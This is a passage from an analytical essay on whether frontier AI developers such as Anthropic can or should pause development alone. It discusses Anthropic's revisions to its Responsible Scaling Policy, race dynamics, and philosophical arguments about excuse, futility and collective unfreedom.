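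On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI can hardly have written this in response to an announcement made that day. By early December, Anthropic's rivals had had too little time to show whether they would follow its delay.

### The race to the top

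Amodei's Race to the Top is a theory of why rivals follow. Amodei wrote in November that once a few recruits have told other employers which practice won them over, those employers "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Media attention can have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that a company publishes. Rivals don't need to share that company's values for any of this to work.

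Altman's promise about evaluators is a good example of fast copying, but it is hard to tell whether this mechanism caused it. Altman answered within hours, before many recruits could have turned OpenAI down over the issue. He had other reasons to act. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and members of Congress were demanding action on AI.

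Mowshowitz objects that a company leading the field also encourages others to race to superintelligence. He likes the way recruits spread good practices, but he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice that mattered little to them. Other employers would then overestimate its importance.

A pause is also harder to spread through competition than most safety practices. Rivals copy a practice because it helps them recruit or sell, and using outside evaluators can do that without slowing development much. A pause makes customers wait longer for better models and may drive away researchers who joined to build them. It could still attract researchers worried about safety, so Anthropic would probably keep some influence even if it lost the lead by pausing.

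### Could a pause by Anthropic start a wider one?

Supporters of a lone pause want Anthropic to go beyond a six-week delay. It would stop all work on making its models more capable for about three months, move everyone to safety research and let outsiders check that it had done so. It would also explain publicly that continuing was too dangerous and ask the other developers to join.

The supporters think this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google, because their leaders have said they would be willing to stop together with others. It might also persuade governments that the danger is real. After Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers might not join, but the supporters doubt they could catch up much in three months.

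Critics reply that Anthropic could make such an announcement only once, because if nobody followed, it would have given up part of its lead and its next appeal would carry less weight. The conditional promises would also put less pressure on rivals than supporters expect, because Altman could answer that Google was still training, and Hassabis that xAI was. Germany's reaction to Mythos Preview shows that restraint can influence governments, but not that it can get a rival to stop training.

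American companies also have to consider China. In his September essay, Amodei warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he said that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A three-month pause would normally be shorter than the lead, but a developer could not repeat such pauses indefinitely.

Anthropic could reduce the risk of pausing alone by pausing in stages, as Gorbachev did when he repeatedly extended his moratorium. It could stop for six weeks and promise to stop for another six if OpenAI or Google matched it. If neither did, it would have lost six weeks and learned something about its rivals. OpenAI seems the most likely to follow, because it had already paused frontier training once that year and Altman had raised a coordinated pause with his staff. The nuclear cases suggest that a rival's existing willingness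 to stop matters more than the example set by the first party to stop.

### How to tell whether a rival has followed

If another developer slowed down soon after Anthropic, we would first need evidence that it had given up something comparable to show that it had followed. It might, for example, have postponed a scheduled training run. An endorsement or a new safety document would not be enough. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the run had been due and that the company had not moved the work elsewhere.

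We would also need to know when and why the rival decided to slow down. OpenAI's pause in August cannot have been a response to Amodei's call in September. An accident, a government order or a shortage of chips could also slow two companies at about the same time. Board papers or messages to staff from before and after Anthropic's announcement would help show why the rival slowed down.

The clearest evidence would be a rival that kept adjusting to Anthropic's actions, for example by extending its pause when Anthropic did and resuming when Anthropic resumed. The Soviet Union behaved like this when it said in December 1986 that it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of the new year, and then did so.

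Observers would also need time to tell whether a rival had failed to follow, because a model released in January 2027 could come from a training run that finished before Anthropic's announcement. If a rival brought its next run forward after learning of the delay, that would be more telling, because it would suggest that Anthropic's restraint had sped up the race.

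## If rivals would carry on, does that excuse racing?

A developer that expects its rivals to ignore a lone pause still has to decide whether to race. Anthropic has explained its decision in unusual detail, because it once promised to pause under certain conditions and later had to say why it was withdrawing the promise. The Wall Street Journal attributed the withdrawal to competitive pressure. But a company that cites competition may mean that it had no choice, that it chose well, or that its choice made no difference, and each claim needs different evidence.

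### The promise and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required more capable models to meet higher AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules.

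The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

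Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and dropped the promise. It kept its existing safeguards but now separated what it would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommended for the whole industry.

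Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Both remarks are still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its list on 2 December.

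Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials didn't show that the risk was high, and stronger models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

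The company also doubted that it could ever meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". This was a good reason to expect a long pause under the old rules, but the company could still have followed them by not building models that needed safeguards it couldn't provide.

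### The commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments, set out in Appendix A of its policy, that bind it only if its rivals meet a stated condition. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also counts if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely.

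| Scenario | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic in the lead" | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | It will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| "Competitors have strong safety measures" | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | It will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
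| "General upleveling" | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

These commitments don't cover what people usually mean by a race, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case. It did write that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and when it revised the policy in April, it said it was still "free" to pause development whenever it thought fit. A company that says it is free to pause can hardly cite the same policy as proof that it is forced to race.

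In November 2026 the first commitment came close to applying. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors it had met the automated research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold. METR had been less sure about Anthropic's July models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

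Even if Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, it would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It probably lacks that evidence, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nor is there strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model can show that the model is safe. The appendix therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to delay anything in November. The company delayed its next pretraining run anyway, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

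### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defended it in a personal capacity, arguing that the old rules might have required a pause of several years, which would not be a good idea for Anthropic "on the merits". He also argued that some companies close behind would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", and that a company that stopped to raise the alarm while the evidence of danger was ambiguous would look deluded.

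Karnofsky also thought the promise had made it harder to assess risks honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company might have to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want its assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

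He believes pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about what they might be, but he isn't confident that he could define them well enough for a public promise. His argument is therefore mainly against promising in advance to pause, and a developer could accept it and still decide to pause.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, in which case the company believed it would lose its place in safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was best. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting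 such risks in a report would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause.

They also point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. Under the old policy, it would start with strong safeguards and might weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs. A company that isn't sure what its rivals are doing would have kept the stronger safeguards under the old policy but can now keep the weaker ones.

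In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty but argued that it had broken promises people relied on. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that the company would never change them.

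Another complaint is that the promise never bound anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed it at all. Habryka argued that a company can't make firm commitments while testing different ones to see which work best. If they are right, people who relied on the promise made a mistake, but Anthropic may also seem to have had no binding promise to break.

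These two complaints are compatible, because a promise can give other people a claim on a company even if nothing stops the company from breaking it. Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, but most readers would have expected it to change the details and keep the central promise. Karnofsky accepts that people got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, thinks the company's earlier statements showed poor judgement and deserve criticism.

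Anthropic seems to have broken its word, though openly and before the promise had required it to stop. It may still have been right to do so. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold it to account for breaking its promise. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason still owes something to the people who relied on it.

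### Whether a company's own rule can force it to pause

If Anthropic had reached the point where its promise applied and had stopped, it might have said that its own policy forced it to pause. That would be true only if someone else could have held Anthropic to the policy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release, and the plan worked because the crew controlled the ropes.

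At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. With the board's agreement, the people who would have to order a pause can therefore change the rule that requires it. They also have the final say on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In 2023 it promised to define each safety level before it built models that needed the level below, and in March 2025 it dropped a version of this promise. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level, it decided that the level's security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers didn't depend on such theft. The argument may have been correct, but the change shows that a company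 that writes its own rules can relax them when they become hard to meet. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%.

A rule that a company can change might still force it to pause if breaking the rule would be ruinous. On Cohen's account, Anthropic would then have had no acceptable way to continue. But when the company dropped its promise, its valuation more than doubled within about three months, although it lost some people's trust. The growth had other causes, but Anthropic clearly survived the criticism.

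Karnofsky objects that Anthropic couldn't revise the policy whenever it liked, because he had to push for the new version for about a year. A rule that takes a year to change could hold a company back for a few months after its leaders have changed their minds. But that delay depends on how long the board takes to decide, and the leaders could ask it to hurry.

A self-imposed rule can force a pause if the company gives someone else the power to enforce it. Anthropic, for example, could sign a contract requiring the operators of its data centres to block a training job until outside evaluators approve it. If the evaluators withheld approval, Anthropic could not train there, even though it had freely agreed to the arrangement. California's frontier AI law provides some outside enforcement by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But developers can change those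 frameworks, and Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law.

### Excuse, justification and futility

A driver caught speeding might say that the accelerator had jammed. That is an excuse, because the driver admits that speeding was bad but denies being fully responsible for it. A driver who was taking a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, because that driver accepts responsibility but denies that speeding was wrong in the circumstances. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction famous in the 1950s. A third driver might say that everyone else was speeding too, so one car slowing down would not have made the road safer. This is a claim of futility, in which the driver doesn't deny having had a choice but denies that it mattered.

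A developer that says "I had no choice" is offering an excuse, and it needs to show that it had no acceptable alternative. Anthropic's policy instead contains a justification. The company compared pausing with continuing and judged that pausing could lead to a "less safe" world. That comparison would be pointless unless Anthropic could do either.

Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Although that sounds more like an excuse, "cannot" must mean that Anthropic thought the commitment unwise, because it had made much the same commitment for more than two years and could have kept complying by pausing whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which further suggests that it was not forced. In February 2026 no reckless rival was overtaking a paused Anthropic, so the company was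 acting on a forecast.

Karnofsky wrote that he was "affirmatively excited" about the new policy, and that he had been pushing for it mainly because he thought the old one was badly designed. Few people talk like this about something they have been forced to do. Olsaretti and Colburn judge whether an act is voluntary by the person's reasons for it, so on their accounts someone who drops a promise because they think the replacement is better does so voluntarily.

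Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came closer to claiming that stopping would be futile. He said it wouldn't help anyone, and described a scenario in which others go ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with the justification that Anthropic makes the world safer by racing, because if it has enough influence to do that, it seems to have enough to make the world more dangerous too.

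Anthropic could reply that rivals would soon build equally capable models without it, but nobody else would do its safety research. That position is coherent, but Amodei has conceded that a leading developer speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic's work on capabilities can't be entirely replaceable. To justify racing, Anthropic has to show that its safety work and influence do enough good to outweigh the danger added by its speed.

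The strength of the argument also depends on the length of the pause. According to the policy, responsible developers that paused would lose their ability to do safety research, which is plausible if a company stops for years while its rivals advance. But a three-month pause would almost certainly not destroy Anthropic, and its researchers could spend those months on safety. The argument may therefore justify refusing to promise an open-ended pause, but it gives little reason to reject a short one.

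### The chemist and the keener man

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist who faces a similar argument. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor and his wife has to work to support them, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

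George has two different reasons to accept. His family needs the money, and if they need it badly enough, he may be forced to take the job, like a worker who would otherwise go hungry. The other reason is that a keener man would take the job if George refused. If George inherited a fortune, the first reason would disappear, but the second would be as strong as before. Nobody would say that a rich George was forced to make weapons because someone else would make them faster. A developer that races because its rivals are less careful is in the same position as the rich George.

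Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best consequences. A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to prevent others from doing. If George had to give up his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans made this useful, he would lose his integrity.

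This objection applies less to Anthropic as a company than to some of its employees. George thinks the laboratory's work should not be done at all. Amodei joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and he believes its risks depend heavily on how people build it, so building AI doesn't go against his convictions. But an employee who thinks it wrong to expose everyone to a risk of extinction, whatever others do, faces the same conflict as George. Mowshowitz considers the case for refusing to impose such a risk reasonably strong, and credits the point to Thomas.

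Even if only consequences matter, George's argument is better than a developer's. The laboratory has one vacancy, so by taking the job George keeps the keener man out of it. Anthropic doesn't keep anyone out by racing. OpenAI, Google and xAI continue to train models alongside it, and Anthropic can make them more careful only by influencing them.

George would also do good by working slowly. But if the laboratory would dismiss him unless he produced as much as the keener man would have, taking the job would not slow the research, and the older chemist's argument would be much weaker. A frontier developer is in this position because it has to advance about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier.

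Anthropic can still try to do the same work more safely and get others to copy it. Amodei relies on this when he writes that with many companies able to build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously". Some evidence supports this. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and they report that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they worry that competitors will treat Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

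### A bean from every bowl

Jonathan Glover examined claims of futility in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred hungry bandits raiding a village of a hundred people, with each bandit taking one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each of them takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. But the bandits eat as much as before, and the villagers still go hungry.

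Glover concluded that a harm can count even if it is too small for anyone to notice. In his example, each bandit takes a hundredth of each of a hundred people's lunches, which adds up to one stolen lunch. Other harms occur only when the total passes a threshold. In an election, for example, one vote may decide the result or have no effect on it. In such cases, a person should consider the chance that their own action will push the total past the threshold.

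AI risk probably includes harms of both kinds, but a frontier developer's contribution to either is much more than negligible. There are only a few such companies, and in Gan's model of three equal labs, one lab slowing down alone made a catastrophe considerably less likely. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, but this doesn't show that the delay was futile. The extra time may seem trivial to each person, but everyone in the world would get it, and governments and safety researchers could use it.

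Glover also considered a defense of harmful work that is harder to answer, which is that someone else would do it anyway. If a replacement would do exactly the same thing at the same time, refusing prevents none of the harm, and someone who judges only by consequences must look for side effects, such as the example set by refusing. But this defense requires a nearly perfect replacement. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals might take over its customers within months, but they might take much longer to make some of the discoveries its researchers would have made. A developer that says stopping would be futile needs evidence of how fully and how soon its rivals would replace its work, beyond the fact that it has rivals.

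### When every developer reasons this way

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 several OpenAI staff who were worried about its approach to safety left to found Anthropic. Musk also fell out with OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI, which he presented as a safer alternative. Each group had other motives, but each could say that AI would be in worse hands without it, and this reasoning helped add three developers to a race their founders feared.

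At least some of these developers must be wrong about their rivals. If we ranked them by how careful they are, only the most careful could truthfully say that all the others were worse, and the least careful would be wrong about every one of them. But even the least careful may sincerely believe that it is the best, because it knows its own good intentions better than anyone else's and has a financial interest in a flattering comparison.

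Such errors can add up. Suppose one reckless company is developing AI, with a 20% chance of disaster, and three others are considering joining. Each would add 10 percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race but expects to remove 15 through its safety work, so each thinks it would make the world safer. If each company's safety work removes only 5 points, the chance of disaster rises to 35%. All four companies are then racing, and three of them believe that stopping would make things worse.

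The outcome can be bad even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Alder and Rowan are the only two developers. The chance of disaster is 20% if one races alone and 18% if both race, because each then keeps a check on the other. If Rowan is going to race, Alder lowers the danger by racing too, and vice versa. Each therefore has a sound justification for racing, but together they run an 18% risk that they could have avoided entirely if both had stopped.

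Anthropic's policy has rules for decisions that rest on this kind of comparison, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. In such an analysis, the company argues that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But those risks are unavoidable only from Anthropic's point of view. OpenAI could use the same method and count the risks from Anthropic's models as unavoidable. If every developer did this, each might correctly report that it added little risk, and none would take responsibility for the total.

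The policy includes some protection against this. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report. If Anthropic also judges that the risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement matters because the justification works only while rivals are racing, and a developer that sincerely regrets having to rely on it should be trying to end the race.

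By this standard, Anthropic did too little at first. Williams and Freund wrote that its efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to lag behind what its own argument called for. Mowshowitz complained that its leaders had for years failed to say plainly how bad the situation was. Since then, Amodei has called for the whole field to slow down and outlined laws to bring this about. These steps make it more credible for Anthropic to defend racing by saying that its rivals would carry on. They also commit it to dropping that defense if those rivals become willing to stop under conditions it can verify.

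## Can each developer be free to pause while all of them together are not?

If every developer races because the others do, it may seem that each of them could stop but the group could not. G. A. Cohen, who held that people are forced when they have no acceptable alternative, also argued that a group can be unfree to do something that each of its members is free to do. His argument was about workers, and it needs some changes before it applies to AI developers.

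### Ten people and one key

Cohen imagined ten people in a room whose only exit is a locked door. There is one key in the room, and anyone who picks it up can open the door and leave. But a jailer has installed sensors that let only one person through. The door then shuts, and nobody still inside can ever open it again. As it happens, nobody tries to leave.

Cohen argued that each of the ten is free to leave, because nothing would stop any one of them from picking up the key and walking out. But each is free only as long as none of the others leaves, since at most one person can. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, because the ten can't all do what each is individually free to do.

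He used the room to answer a common defence of capitalism. Its defenders say that nobody has to remain a worker, since anyone can save, borrow and open a shop, as many poor immigrants have done. Cohen accepted much of this. He thought there were more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave. But the routes are few compared with the number of workers, and an economy of owners and employees would collapse if most of the employees became owners. He therefore called the workers "an imprisoned class", in a passage quoted by Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*

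A worker who is free to leave might not see why this matters. Cohen appealed to solidarity in his answer. Some workers want their coworkers to escape too, so opening a shop of their own would not give them what they want if those coworkers stayed behind.

Collective unfreedom is not always regrettable. In another of Cohen's examples, a hotel with a hundred guests offers a coach trip with forty seats, and only thirty guests want to go. Each guest is free to go even though they can't all go, and nobody has reason to complain.

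### Is each person free, and is the group unfree?

Some critics doubted that individual workers are as free as Cohen said. George Brenkert challenged the inference that each worker is free to leave because there are more exits than people trying to use them. Cohen restated and defended the inference in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985). It is plausible in simple cases. If nine doors are open and four people are heading for them, a fifth person can leave too.

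Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, objected that getting out for a while differs from getting out for good. He imagined a prison that releases any hard-working prisoner for six months. Each has a 5% chance of doing well outside and winning a lottery, which means never having to return. The rest go back, and must work and save for a year before they can try again. Ehring gave staying in prison a value of 10, permanent release 50 and a failed attempt 5. An attempt is worth 7.25 on average (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5), which isn't especially bad. The prisoners are free to leave for six months, but in an important sense they are still forced to remain prisoners.

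Ehring concluded that freedom and coercion are matters of degree in such cases, so there is no definite answer to whether workers are forced to work. One of his referees added that an alternative with an acceptable average value may still be too risky to count as a real option. Suppose that anything below 4 is a disaster, and that an alternative has an 80% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 1. Its average value is 4.2, but it has a 20% chance of disaster. Similarly, a pause that would probably cost a developer little could be unacceptable if it had a 20% chance of bankrupting the company.

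Others questioned whether the group is unfree. John Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom*, separated three claims that he thought Cohen had conflated: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers are collectively unfree, and that they are forced to sell their labour. He answered the second by pointing out that the subscribers to a telephone system can't all make calls at once, yet nobody thinks the telephone makes them unfree.

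Cohen could have replied that telephone users, like the hotel guests, are collectively unfree in a way that does no harm. But he would then have needed to explain why the locked room is worse. Schmidt explains the difference without relying on collective unfreedom. He compares Cohen's room with one that all ten people can leave, one after another. The second room seems to contain more freedom, even if nobody leaves either room. Yet each person in either room is free to leave, so adding up their individual freedoms, as most theorists do, seems to give the same total for both.

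Schmidt solves this puzzle with the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, people are less free if someone else has unchecked power over their options, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In Cohen's room, each prisoner could take away almost all the options of the other nine by walking out. The prisoners therefore dominate one another, which makes each of them less free.

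They also have very little control over this power. Once someone has left, nobody can reopen the door or punish that person. Each prisoner could stop the others from leaving only by going first, which would lock nine people up for life. Schmidt compares this with the case of Maria, who could stop Joe from repeatedly humiliating her in public only by shooting him. Few people would say that Maria has control over Joe's power.

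This also explains why the telephone is harmless. One subscriber can't cut off another, and many subscribers would have to act together to block a call. The telephone also gives each of them new options.

### Three things a developer could stop

People who ask whether AI developers can stop may mean any of three things. A developer can *stop its own work*, for example by training no stronger models for a year. It might want to *stop without losing its place*, so that it resumes with about the same rank and share of customers. Or it might want to *halt the frontier*, so that nobody's models exceed the highest capability yet reached.

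The table applies these to a one-year pause by each of five developers. The middle column is a judgement, since none of them has paused for that long.

| Developer | Stop its own work | Stop without losing its place | Halt the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alone | Only jointly | Only jointly |
| OpenAI | Alone | Only jointly | Only jointly |
| Google | Alone | Only jointly, though its other businesses would carry on | Only jointly |
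| Meta | Alone | Only jointly, though it has less of a lead to lose | Only jointly |
| xAI | Alone | Only jointly, though it has less of a lead to lose | Only jointly |

Shorter pauses would change some of the entries. A developer might keep its place after pausing for six weeks. The leader could even halt the frontier alone for a short time, because the highest capability reached so far would not rise until the runner-up passed it. But leads among the American developers are too short for one company to do this for a year.

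Even the five American developers together might not be able to halt the frontier for a year. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China is right, Chinese developers could catch up within that time and advance the frontier while all five were paused. Five companies may therefore be enough for a halt of a few months, but a halt of several years would have to include every developer in the world that could catch up in that time.

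Much of the disagreement about whether developers can stop comes from switching between these acts. Anthropic called a lone pause achievable because a company can stop its own work, while people who say that no company can risk one are worried that it would lose its place. Both can be right, even if no company can halt frontier development alone.

The workers' solidarity has a parallel among AI executives. An executive who only wants to stop taking part in something dangerous can do so by stopping the company's own work. One who wants the danger to end gets much less from being free to pause, because the other companies keep racing. A lone pause may still slow progress at the frontier, as Gan's model of three labs suggests, but it doesn't halt it.

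### How the race reverses Cohen's room

AI developers block one another from pausing by staying in the race, whereas Cohen's prisoners block one another from leaving by leaving themselves. Individual freedom therefore relates to group freedom differently in the two cases.

Suppose that Alder has four rivals and is considering pausing for a year. Each rival that keeps training during the pause will take an eighth of Alder's customers. If Alder pauses alone, it loses half of them. If one rival pauses too, it loses three-eighths, and if all four do, it loses none. If Alder can bear losing a quarter of its customers but no more, it can pause once two rivals agree to join it.

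Only one person can leave the locked room, and whoever leaves makes escape impossible for the rest. Pausing has the opposite effect on others, because each developer that pauses reduces what the rest would lose by pausing. For a developer to stop with acceptable losses, a minimum number must stop, which in Alder's case is three of the five.

None of the three acts therefore involves collective unfreedom in Cohen's sense, where each individual is free to do something but the group is not. All five developers can stop their own work at the same time, since one company's stopping doesn't prevent another from doing so. Stopping without losing one's place and halting the frontier are the reverse of Cohen's case, because the group can do both but no developer can do either alone for long.

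Cohen's structure does apply to winning the race. Any of the leading companies may be able to finish first, but they can't all do so. Each would also be free to race ahead during a joint pause, but only if the others kept to it.

It can also arise among developers that want to stop. Suppose three of the five are careful and two are reckless, and the careful ones all believe at least one careful company must remain at the frontier. Any two of them could leave with a clear conscience if the third stayed, but all three could not. Their situation would resemble that of three people in Cohen's room if the door let only two of them out.

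This belief is a standard that the careful companies set for themselves, and nobody forces them to keep racing. This matters for a developer such as Anthropic, which says that the world would be less safe if responsible companies fell behind. That argument can require some responsible company to keep developing without requiring Anthropic to. If Anthropic thought OpenAI or Google careful enough, it could pause by its own standard. To use the argument to justify continuing, it has to maintain that none of its main rivals is careful enough, and they may say the same about Anthropic.

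### Power over one another

Schmidt's idea of domination fits AI developers better than it fits the workers Cohen wrote about. Schmidt concedes that employers seem to have more power over workers than other workers do. But frontier developers have a great deal of power over one another.

Any one developer near the frontier can effectively block a halt by continuing. If four stop and one continues, models keep getting stronger. The telephone system is different because one subscriber acting alone can't defeat the others. A developer that wants a halt needs every rival near the frontier to stop too, and it can't overrule any of them.

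If critics are right about the risk of catastrophe, each developer also has a power more like that of the prisoner who walks out. One company's mistake could permanently take away everyone else's options, and nobody could punish the company afterwards. Some developers say they must build advanced AI before someone less careful does. In Schmidt's terms, they are trying to control a rival's power by acquiring the same power. He thinks people are badly placed if they can prevent domination only by dominating others, and the public would be under the power of whichever company won.

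Pausing does not remove this dependence. Schmidt describes a variant of the room in which nine prisoners are guilty and the tenth is innocent. If someone leaves, the guilty who remain will serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner, if still inside, will stay there for life. The innocent prisoner may leave only after two hours. Leaving then would wrong nobody, but until then this prisoner's future depends on what the others do. A developer that has paused while its rivals race is in a similar position, because it has stopped adding to the danger but is still exposed to it.

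Domination is normally something people suffer, and Schmidt holds that freedom ultimately matters because it is valuable to individuals. The companies' power over one another therefore matters mainly because of how it affects people, most of whom don't work for any of the five.

### Competition as a force on owners

Cohen wrote about what capitalism does to workers, but an older idea in the Marxist tradition is that it also coerces the owners. Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that each capitalist feels the laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws", because a firm has to keep expanding just to preserve what it has. He thought a capitalist piles up wealth as one wheel in a social mechanism, unlike a miser, who does so out of personal obsession.

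In the same discussion, however, Marx observed that owners alone decide how much of their profit to spend and how much to reinvest, and he called this division the owner's "deliberate act". The two remarks are compatible if people can be forced to do what they are free to do. But Marx also drew on a 1795 account of Manchester, where manufacturers at first lived like misers and later grew accustomed to luxury. Owners who could afford luxury could presumably have reinvested more slowly. Marx replied in part that showing off wealth becomes a business necessity because it helps a firm get credit.

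James Crotty, an American economist who combined Marx's ideas with those of Keynes, tried to explain when competition becomes coercive. *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* (Crotty 2000) examines industries such as steel, cars and semiconductors, where firms spend enormous sums on equipment that is worth far less anywhere else. Crotty cites a study which found that aerospace equipment sold outside the industry for only a third of its replacement cost. Firms in such industries may keep going for years while losing money, because leaving would mean a certain large loss, while staying gives them some chance of surviving to earn high profits.

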